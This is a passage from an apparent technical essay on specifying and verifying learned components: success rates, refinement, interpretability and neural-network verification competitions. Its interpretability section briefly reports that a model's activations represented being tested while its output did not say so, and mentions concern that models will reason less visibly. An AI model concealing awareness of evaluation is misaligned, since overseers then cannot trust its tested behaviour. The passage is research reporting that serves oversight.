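| Fine night | Pedestrian | 85% | 15% |
| Fine night | Vehicle | 15% | 85% |

The figures only illustrate the format. In the example, the fine-day target is higher for pedestrians than for vehicles because many people are out walking and their safety takes priority. The two tables don't specify what share of the objects are pedestrians. On a fine day, a component that exactly matches its matrix is right 85 percent of the time if half the objects are pedestrians, but 81 percent of the time if one in ten is.

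A second example, with invented numbers, shows why the mix matters. A detector must be right at least 95 percent of the time, and a manufacturer sells the same detector in two towns:

| Condition | Correct (invented) | Share of inputs, dry town | Share of inputs, wet town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 99% | 40% | 20% |
| Fine night | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Rainy day | 96% | 20% | 20% |
| Rainy night | 80% | 10% | 30% |
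| **Overall** | | **95.3%** | **91.5%** |

The same detector, with the same weights, passes in the dry town and fails in the wet one. Even in the dry town, rainy nights account for a tenth of the inputs but 43 percent of the errors, and the detector's good record in sunshine doesn't make a pedestrian any safer on a rainy night.

The manufacturer could instead require 95 percent in every condition. An average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it, so a detector that passes in all four conditions passes under any mix of them. The detector in the table would fail in both towns, and its engineers would know to improve it for rainy nights.

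But "rainy night" is a mix of drizzle and downpour, lit and unlit streets. Engineers can divide it further, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and each needs enough test images. The mix also changes after release. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want developers to keep comparing operational data with the test data, which they can do only if someone wrote down what the test data was meant to represent.

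### Errors of different gravity

A single success rate also counts every error equally. Dong and colleagues give the example of a component that reads traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is a safety failure but mistaking green for red mainly affects performance. Two classifiers with the same 1% error rate can therefore differ greatly in safety if one makes only the first mistake and the other only the second. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency rather than by what the people affected need.

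Developers can give each kind of error its own δ. SMIRK has one limit for missed pedestrians and another for false detections, which could make the car brake needlessly. Its developers rated both errors as potentially fatal, but judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed and cannot counteract sudden needless braking. Developers can also weight the errors, as KinyaMed's did by giving a missed critical case ten times the weight of any other error. The weight needs a justification as much as δ does, and KinyaMed's developers concede that they had none for theirs.

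Even a weighted average can be misleading when disasters are rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still get a good average.

### Humanity's First Exam

Measurements of current models also show the difference between Model A and Model B. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill.

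Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four had solved its original. On the remaining questions, individuals were right 91 percent of the time.

Each model answered each question six times. From these runs the researchers calculated the chance of success on one try, the chances of at least one success and of four successes in four tries, and the chance that all 16 answers are right when a model answers every question in a family four times. Four of the models show the range:

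| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on one try, but got all 16 answers right in only 86 percent of families on average. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a single error among 16 answers fails the family. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles Model A. It has nearly the same figure in all three single-question columns, which means it fails about 2 percent of the questions almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to Model B, since it gets many questions right on some runs but not others. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions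 that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Small changes to a question also mattered. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it 78 times in 108 runs, and failed the other three questions 11 times in total. Checkers had found nothing ambiguous in it. A test set containing only one of the other three questions would have missed the problem.

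About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks.

These results depend on D and on the oracle, as any success rate does. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers counted refusals as failures. If they had counted refusals and cut-off answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 percent on whole families instead of 63.0.

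### Whether a success rate is a specification

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Berry argues that a success rate can be part of a genuine specification. Berry accepts that nobody can write a usable rule that picks out all and only the images containing stop signs. Berry's specification instead consists of the measures developers use, the values they accept, and the facts about the context that justify those values.

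Berry's example is a program that searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of these contain one. Its *recall*, the share of stop signs found, is 190/200 = 95 percent. Its *precision*, the share of returned images that are right, is 190/400 = 47.5 percent. If the program is collecting training images, low precision is tolerable, because people can check 400 images faster than 1,000. The same scores may be unacceptable in a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check and false detections would cause sudden stops and rear-end collisions.

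Berry proposes setting the accepted values at what people achieve on the same task, and guesses that this is about 99 percent for stop signs. By that standard, the program's recall of 95 percent is too low even for collecting training images, because people who check only the 400 returned images can't recover the ten it missed. But human performance isn't always a demanding standard. The best models beat the 91 percent that individual people scored on one try at the easy questions Kelly and colleagues used. Berry also admits that the resulting specification is vague. For example, it doesn't settle what to do when a component narrowly misses one threshold and beats all the others.

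*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) takes the opposing view that learned components have no specification in the traditional sense, because nothing states whether the output for a given input is correct. Developers expect some wrong answers, and might be happy with 30 percent right on a hard problem. On this view, a success rate is an *acceptance criterion*, a test for deciding whether to use the component. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives such criteria a form close to Berry's, with a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. But it treats the criteria as derived from the requirements, and warns developers to check whether a component could satisfy every criterion and still fail to serve the requirement's purpose.

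The two sides largely agree on the facts but differ over what a specification has to do. Once D, O and δ are fixed, the formula is exact and either true or false of a given component. That is enough for a buyer choosing between two detectors, but not for an investigator after a crash, because a detector that missed the pedestrian may still have met its requirement. A success rate below 100 percent isn't even a partial specification, because it allows any output for any single image as long as errors are rare enough elsewhere. If a formal specification has to determine whether any given input-output pair is acceptable, the opposing view is right. Berry is right that the context belongs in the requirement, since without it nobody can say whether 95 percent is good enough.

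Aviation also uses rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But for ordinary aircraft software, written requirements define what counts as an error, and the rate limits how often they may happen. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle has to decide what counts as an error in each image.

Some requirements for such components can be stated without probabilities. SMIRK's detector must process at least ten images a second, and must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. The second requirement has no percentage attached, and the simulator can check it for every output. Engineers can also state, and sometimes prove, some exact properties that rule out particular wrong outputs. But so far they can state the main requirement, that the detector find the pedestrians in ordinary camera images, only as a probability.

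## Why the requirement cannot be broken down into smaller ones

A requirement can contain a percentage and still break down into smaller ones. Suppose a machine that sorts letters may send at most 2 percent of them to the wrong bin. One part reads the postcode and another moves the letter. If the first part is wrong for at most 1.5 percent of letters and the second for at most 0.5 percent, the machine meets the requirement, because a letter reaches the right bin whenever both parts work. Two teams can therefore build and test the parts separately. It is hard to find parts of a pedestrian detector for which such an argument works.

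### What a refinement has to achieve

Lower-level requirements R₁, …, Rₙ refine a requirement R if engineers can check each one separately and if together they imply R:

R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ ⇒ R

DO-178C also requires that programmers be able to write code directly from the lowest-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that engineers can split a requirement only after splitting the function into smaller functions, because each lower-level requirement must apply to something.

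Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally can't break down a requirement that they implement with a neural network. If engineers could, they would program the smaller requirements by hand and wouldn't need a network. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of hand-made decompositions by finding better ones in training. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore attribute the difficulty to the tasks people use networks for, rather than to the networks themselves.

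ACAS Xu is an exception, because its designers had a complete table and trained networks only to save memory. The argument also assumes that people could program every subproblem by hand. A team could instead split a task into several learned parts, each with its own success rate, like the parts of the letter sorter. Whether the detector's requirement can be refined into smaller ones therefore depends on how well particular splits work.

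### Splitting by concept

Suppose engineers train a separate network to find each of the obvious parts of a pedestrian (head, torso, arms and legs) and combine the results with a definition like Salay and Czarnecki's. For an image x, let hᵢ(x) be what the i-th part detector finds and cᵢ(x) what it should find. Let g be the definition, which takes a list of parts and returns "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and let y(x) be the right answer according to people. The complete detector is f(x) = g(h₁(x), …, hₖ(x)).

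If every part detector is right about an image, and the definition gives the right answer for the parts that are really there, then f is right too. So f can fail only if a part detector fails or the definition does:

Pr[f(x) ≠ y(x)] ≤ Pr[h₁(x) ≠ c₁(x)] + … + Pr[hₖ(x) ≠ cₖ(x)] + Pr[g(c₁(x), …, cₖ(x)) ≠ y(x)]

The last term is the error of the definition itself. It covers images where a perfect list of body parts still leads to the wrong answer, such as images of a shop mannequin or a wheelchair user whose legs are under a blanket.

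Suppose a definition based on four parts is wrong on 6 percent of images, and the detector for each part is wrong on 1 percent. The detectors' errors affect at most 4 percent of images, and they can either add to the definition's errors or accidentally correct them, so the total error is between 2 and 10 percent. If engineers reduce each detector's error to 0.1 percent, the total is between 5.6 and 6.4 percent. Better detectors can only bring the total closer to the definition's own error of 6 percent.

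A short proof shows that the corresponding term for merge sort is zero. Nobody can derive the term for pedestrians, because no fact about legs and heads determines how often a list of body parts leads to a different answer from the one people would give. Engineers can measure it by asking people to mark the body parts in a sample of images and to decide which images show a pedestrian, but the second set of labels is the same oracle that the original requirement needed. The result also depends on the input distribution. Disagreements would probably be more common near a hospital, where more people use wheelchairs.

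The part detectors have the same problem, because "leg" has no exact definition over pixels either. Splitting it into thigh, shin and foot produces another sum that also ends with a definition error.

Consider a text classifier that labels messages as threats. A developer might define a threat as a message that mentions a harm, directs it at the reader and presents the writer as willing to cause it. But "I know which school your children go to" can be a threat even though it mentions no harm, and "I'll kill you if you eat the last biscuit" is usually a joke even though it meets all three conditions. For a text generator, the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, but its acceptability can't be split into a separate judgment of each token. In "The last train leaves at nine", the word "nine" is wrong only if the train leaves at another time, and in that case the same word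 could be correct in "The last train doesn't leave at nine".

### Splitting by layer or neuron

A network computes in layers, so it can be split at any middle layer. Suppose the network must give an output with property B for every input with property A, and let σ be the set of all values at the chosen layer from which the remaining layers produce an output with property B. Then σ ⇒ B is true by definition, and A ⇒ σ is true exactly when the whole network meets its requirement. So if a network meets an exact requirement, a valid split of that requirement exists at every layer.

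Writing σ down in a usable form is harder. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that looks for simple conditions of this kind. It runs a trained network on many inputs and records the *activations* at one layer, meaning the numbers that its neurons produce. It then fits a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the activations that predicts some property of the output. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule:

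∀x: σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here F_l(x) denotes the activations at layer l, σ is now a list of thresholds on those activations, and P is the property, such as "the network outputs 5". A separate program called a solver then tries to prove the rule for every input within limits set by the examples that satisfied it.

On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covered 78 percent of the fives in the test images, with no false matches. But it applies to a layer of ten neurons, apparently one for each digit, and requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 while setting upper limits on the other nine, so it nearly restates the output. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer of 32 neurons, where a condition could reveal more about how the network works, but it covered only 18 percent of the twos. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled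 out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

Such rules can make proofs easier. To prove one of the ACAS Xu properties, engineers can prove A ⇒ σ on the first layers and σ ⇒ B on the rest, then reuse the second proof for other properties that end in B. This divides the work of proving a requirement, but somebody must already have stated that requirement exactly.

For the digits, however, the solver proved a rule only about when the network outputs 5, which is different from when the image shows a 5. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that deep networks easily fit training data with random labels. Prophecy could presumably extract rules from a network trained that way, since it would also have layers and activations. The network's answers would be worthless, but the rules would still describe them, because they describe whatever training produced, wanted or not.

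Prophecy can also produce rules that predict when a network is right. These rules depend on human labels and have worked unevenly so far. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 400 images of cars and trucks that it had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. One rule for correct answers had no false matches in the training images, but in the test images, CLIP was correct on 67 percent of the images the rule matched. The published figures imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, which is also 67 percent, so the rule did no better than picking images at random.

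In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tested Prophecy on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The team includes two of Prophecy's authors. Prophecy's rules caught 91 of 1,860 misclassified images and raised 186 false alarms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.06. When the researchers balanced right and wrong answers in the data used to find the rules, the score rose to about 0.50. The new rules caught 74 percent of the errors, but nearly half of their alarms were false. DeepInfer, another tool in the comparison, derives conditions by working backwards from the output through the layers. It couldn't handle images until the researchers changed it to stop at an inner layer, after which it scored 0.63.

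Coming after training does not by itself disqualify these conditions as requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl note that DO-178C lets developers write requirements and code in any order, as long as the final documents fit together. Engineers could therefore inspect a rule about a middle layer and adopt it as a requirement if it is what they want. They would then have to show that the adopted rules together imply that the network finds pedestrians, and a rule about the network's output can't establish that.

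### Interpretability research

Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain what the internal parts of trained networks do. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), one of the field's original aims was to reverse-engineer networks as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. If that worked, the recovered code might provide the missing low-level requirements.

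In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl described interpreting a single neuron's role as impossible for the time being, but recent results are more encouraging. In *Neurons Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the new figures depend on what counts as one job. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions of neurons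 can predict when they will fire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the sampled cases. One neuron adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John.

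A statement such as "this neuron adds 'John' in these contexts" resembles a low-level requirement because engineers can check it separately. It is much harder to show that thousands of such statements together imply that the model answers correctly. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a wrong answer seldom traces back to one neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons per token and the largest needed 21.5 percent, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many.

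Even when we can describe a neuron clearly, we also have to measure how often it succeeds. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two of the largest research groups have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described Google DeepMind's turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with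 safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading what they write will catch fewer problems.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. An auditor can use that finding without fully understanding the model. But the descriptions cover what a model encodes, so people still have to decide what it should do.

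If researchers could trace every step by which a detector decides that a child in a pushchair isn't a pedestrian, engineers would know why it gave that answer and might learn how to change it. They would still need a requirement to determine whether the answer was wrong. However, even partial explanations can suggest such requirements. If researchers found that a detector recognises pedestrians partly by the kerb beside them, engineers could require it to give the same answer without the kerb.

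### Splitting by condition

Engineers can also divide the inputs instead of the network. If every image belongs to exactly one condition, such as a fine day or a rainy night, the law of total probability gives:

Pr[correct] = Pr[condition 1] × Pr[correct | condition 1] + … + Pr[condition m] × Pr[correct | condition m]

Engineers can set a success rate for each condition so that the weighted average reaches the overall target, then test each rate separately. A network that meets every rate also meets the overall requirement, as long as the conditions occur in the stated proportions. This is a valid refinement, and unlike the split by body parts, it has no definition error because the conditions cover all the inputs.

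Nobody can write a detector from the sentence "find 95 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights", just as nobody can write one from the original requirement. Two teams also cannot work on different conditions independently, because retraining a detector for rainy nights changes weights that it also uses on fine days, and may make it worse there. In merge sort, by contrast, a programmer can rewrite the merging step without touching the cutting step. Engineers could train a separate network for each condition, but they would need another component to recognise the condition, and each network's requirement would still be a success rate that cannot be broken down.

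Dividing the requirement into finer conditions doesn't solve the problem. If engineers keep dividing until each condition covers a single image, the requirement becomes a list of labelled examples, which doesn't define the correct output for any other image.

Aravantinos and Diehl use this kind of split for the more modest purpose of justifying the training data. Their example is the requirement that a function recognise obstacles in an urban context. Developers could link every city photograph to this requirement, but identical links would not justify any particular photograph. So Aravantinos and Diehl propose a *domain coverage model*, a document that divides "urban" into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Developers link each image to a situation and each situation to the requirement. The division is too coarse to be useful if too many images belong to one situation, and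 too fine for the data to cover if too few do.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers may not know the right level of detail for a domain coverage model until they have at least some of the data. Writing the model can still expose gaps, such as a missing roundabout, and disagreements, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer, who was otherwise fairly positive, objected that the model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. The objection is fair, since a network can fail at roundabouts even after training on thousands of pictures of them.

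### Training data in place of low-level requirements

If low-level requirements are whatever is needed to produce the code, then a network has an equivalent. Aravantinos and Diehl match the documents of ordinary development with those of a network as follows:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
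| Source code | Hand-written code for the network's structure, and the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data, with less than 100 percent expected to pass |
| Low-level tests | None |

The *learning configuration* includes everything else that affects training, such as the measure of error, the learning rate, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. Together with the data and the architecture, it should determine the weights uniquely.

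Engineers ordinarily write a design specification before they build a component, but nobody can specify a neural network's weights in advance. Kuwajima and colleagues call this lack of a design specification "essential and unavoidable", because the best networks learn large numbers of parameters that engineers could not set by hand. They recommend recording what went into the training so that others can repeat it, and treating the training data as an indirect part of the design. Engineers can look for a network's weak points and add data to address them, although the researchers knew of no widely accepted process for designing such data.

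A computer can build the network from these ingredients, which it couldn't do from the split by condition. But they don't imply the higher-level requirement. Nobody can deduce from the training images, the architecture and the random seed that the detector will find 93 percent of pedestrians, so engineers have to train it and measure. In ordinary software, a programmer can write the merging step from its low-level requirement, and a reviewer can use the same requirement to show that the list will come out sorted.

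The missing implication also affects traceability. Software could record which training images most influenced a given weight, but Aravantinos and Diehl consider such links useless in practice because a reviewer who can't interpret the weight learns nothing from them. They propose recording the engineers' decisions instead. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so they should link each version to the one before it and to a measured score that shows an improvement. The score should reflect the network's purpose. For instance, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable, but not the reverse. If developers change the measure, they must recheck the whole chain of versions.

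Such a record would show why developers preferred the final network to the previous one, but not why the change helped or whether the final network is good enough. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming it was their first attempt. They consider requiring every project to start from an approved list of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some networks improve only after several layers are in place. Suppliers may also object that a full history would reveal trade secrets.

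### Splitting the system around the network

Engineers have had more success splitting the system that contains the network. Kuwajima and colleagues describe automated driving software as separate subsystems for perception, which works out what is around the car; planning, which decides what to do; and control, which operates the steering and brakes. Perception and planning can use learned models, and control can use ordinary algorithms.

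Suppose, for example, that a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour must stop for a person in its path. Perception must report the person from at least 30 metres away, planning must order full braking within half a second, and control must slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. If all three subsystems meet their requirements, the car covers about 7 metres before it starts to brake and 14 metres while braking, so it stops after about 21 metres, with 9 to spare.

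The error bound applies here too, but its term for the split now comes from physics instead of a definition of "pedestrian". Engineers can calculate that term and allow a margin for wet roads. Separate teams can build the subsystems, and after a crash investigators can check whether the perception system reported the person too late or the brakes were too weak.

Splitting the system into perception, planning and control does not divide the requirement on perception. If perception misses 7 percent of pedestrians while planning and control each fail once in 10,000 cases, the total failure rate is at most 7.02 percent, nearly all of it from perception. Further splits can make the learned component's task easier, as the radar does in SMIRK, but the requirement on the network's decision is still a success rate, with no smaller requirements beneath it.

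### In principle or with present knowledge

Nobody currently knows a set of smaller requirements that engineers could check separately, that would together imply the detection rate, and from which someone could build the detector. This doesn't mean that such a requirement can't be decomposed in principle. The split by condition is a valid refinement, and nobody has proved that low-level requirements for detecting pedestrians are impossible. Aravantinos and Diehl say only that refinement "generally" fails, and they expect that more predictable development methods could one day make their tracing scheme obsolete.

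Better knowledge of networks might change part of this. Suppose researchers explained a detector completely and found that it detects 5,000 visual patterns and combines them by a readable rule. Engineers could adopt the patterns as their concepts and the rule as their definition of a pedestrian. Each pattern would have an exact definition over pixels, so programmers could build the detector from the list, and the errors of the parts in the bound would fall to zero. The error of the definition would then equal the detector's whole error rate, and engineers could measure it only by asking people which images show pedestrians.

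## Properties that can be stated exactly and proved

Engineers can state some exact requirements for a pedestrian detector without defining "pedestrian". For example, the detector's answer should stay the same if one pixel of a photograph becomes slightly brighter. Engineers can check this by comparing the detector's outputs for the two photographs, without deciding whether either one shows a pedestrian. Requirements like this are partial specifications, and software can sometimes prove that a network meets them.

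### Small changes to an image

Most work on proving properties of networks concerns *local robustness*, which requires a network to keep its label when an image changes slightly. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write it as follows for an image x that the network F labels i:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every other label j: Fᵢ(x′) − Fⱼ(x′) > 0

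Here Fᵢ(x′) is the network's score for label i, and the network picks the label with the highest score. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one step. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this limit allows about 10^1,466 versions of it, and a proof would cover them all.

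Researchers became interested in robustness because of *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that make a network change its answer. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) shows a street sign that a network labels "bird house" after such a change.

A proof of local robustness shows that the network classifies every version of the image correctly if the label i comes from a person, but only that it classifies them consistently if i is the network's own output.

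No useful classifier could be robust around every possible image. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn any image into any other, so if no such change may alter the label, all images must have the same label. Engineers therefore have to choose the images around which the label must stay fixed.

### Shifts, rotations and reflections

Some larger changes shouldn't affect the answer either. A network f is *invariant* under a set of transformations if, for every transformation T in the set and every image x that the requirement covers:

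f(T(x)) = f(x)

For example, a classifier that reports whether an image shows a pedestrian should give the same answer if the camera tilts by two degrees. A detector that also reports positions needs a different property, *equivariance*, in which the output changes along with the input:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

If the detector reports a pedestrian at column 300 and the whole image moves 10 columns to the right, the detector should report column 310. T moves the image, and T′ adds 10 to the reported column.

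Engineers need to know something about the category to choose the transformations. A pedestrian's mirror image is still a pedestrian, but the mirror image of a "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, so a sign reader should swap those two labels under reflection rather than be invariant. A shift must not move the pedestrian out of the picture. This knowledge is much easier to write down than a definition of "pedestrian".

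### Seshia's classes of properties

In 2018, Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the properties that engineers can specify for networks in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. Seshia later listed the survey's classes by purpose. The examples here are invented:

| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Similar inputs get similar outputs | A slightly brighter photograph keeps its label |
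| Semantic invariance | A change that doesn't affect the meaning doesn't affect the output | A tilted photograph keeps its label |
| Input-output relations | Inputs in one range give outputs in another | Normal engine readings never produce an estimate of under 10 hours of remaining life |
| Monotonicity | Raising an input never lowers the output | More vibration never lowers the estimated wear |
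| Fairness | Similar people get similar results, or groups get equal rates | Changing only an applicant's sex leaves a loan rating unchanged |
| Coverage | Tests exercise enough of the network or its inputs | Every neuron is active in at least one test |
| Distributional guarantees | A result holds if inputs follow a stated distribution | 95 percent of labels are right on the declared mix of weather |

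The survey also covers requirements on whole systems and on training algorithms. For instance, researchers have proved that a training program estimates the direction of each weight adjustment without bias. This proof rules out one kind of programming error, but it doesn't show that the trained model detects pedestrians.

Robustness and invariance suit camera images because they relate one image to another. Input-output relations and monotonicity are most useful when each input number has a known meaning. For example, a set of networks from Collins Aerospace uses a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The company required the networks to keep their estimates within expected ranges, respond in the expected direction when readings shift, and tolerate small disturbances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification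 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

### How a verifier settles one query

A *verifier* takes a network, a precondition such as "every value is within ε of this image", and a postcondition such as "label i keeps the highest score". Together these form a *query*, for which the verifier tries to find a proof or a counterexample.

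A very small invented network shows the steps. Its input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

Each neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0, as neurons in many image networks do. The network's margin, meaning the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, is:

m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The verifier has to show that m is always above 0.

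1. **Search for a counterexample.** The verifier starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers m. The lowest value it can find is 0.5, at x = 1 or x = −1. This isn't yet a proof, because in a large network the search could miss a lower value.
2. **Bound each layer.** Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the property because it lets both neurons reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
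3. **Split the cases.** If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so m is at least 0.5. If x is below 0, h₁ is 0 and the same bound follows. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

If the network had 0.8 instead of 1.5, the search would find x = 1, where m is −0.2, and the verifier would return that input as a counterexample.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and m is at least 0.5. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like these, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits cases when the bounds are still too loose.

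Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. Fifty such neurons give about 10^15 cases. A verifier can skip many of them because it doesn't need to divide a case it has already proved, but it still runs out of time on hard queries.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Its results on four sets of image networks vary widely:

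| Networks | Weights | Allowed change | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Object classifiers for indoor robots | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 1/255 per value | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 colour steps per value | 45 | 0 | 36 |

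The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every query about VGG16 but left 77 unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers combine more kinds of arithmetic, which makes their outputs harder to bound. The organisers had also removed the easy queries from the transformer set, whereas some of the VGG16 queries allowed only a single pixel to change.

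The traffic-sign results show that a network can be accurate without being robust. One of the three classifiers correctly classifies 96 percent of German test signs, but α,β-CROWN couldn't prove any of the 45 robustness queries about the three. The queries cover only nine images, so they give little evidence of how often the classifiers fail.

The competition also included an object detector, a simplified version of the widely used YOLO model. At least one of the detector's boxes had to still find the same object after any allowed change. The winner proved 66 of 72 queries. The detector's images are only 52 pixels square, with 8,112 values each, compared with 691,200 in the driving images described earlier.

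Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Kaulen trained several image classifiers this way for the competition. One network, trained for ε = 2/255, classified 84 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct throughout the allowed region for 66 percent. When Kaulen trained the same design for ε = 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent.

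Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. Because the organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples from that set, a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. Tools don't yet have to supply proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

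### When two sentences mean the same

A small change is harder to define for text than for images, because words don't lie on a numerical scale as colour values do. Counting changed characters works badly. "The brakes are now working" and "The brakes are not working" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while "The car won't stop" is much closer in meaning to the second sentence but shares few of its characters.

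Language software usually turns each word into a *word vector*, a list of numbers learned from the contexts the word appears in. Distances between vectors are often more useful than character counts, but words with opposite meanings can appear in the same contexts. People write "turn the heating up" and "turn the heating down" in similar situations, so "up" and "down" may have similar vectors, and a region around one vector could include the other.

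One solution is to list the allowed substitutes for each word. If S(wₖ) is the list for the k-th word, including the word itself, the requirement on a classifier f is:

f(w₁′, …, wₙ′) = f(w₁, …, wₙ), whenever each wₖ′ is in S(wₖ)

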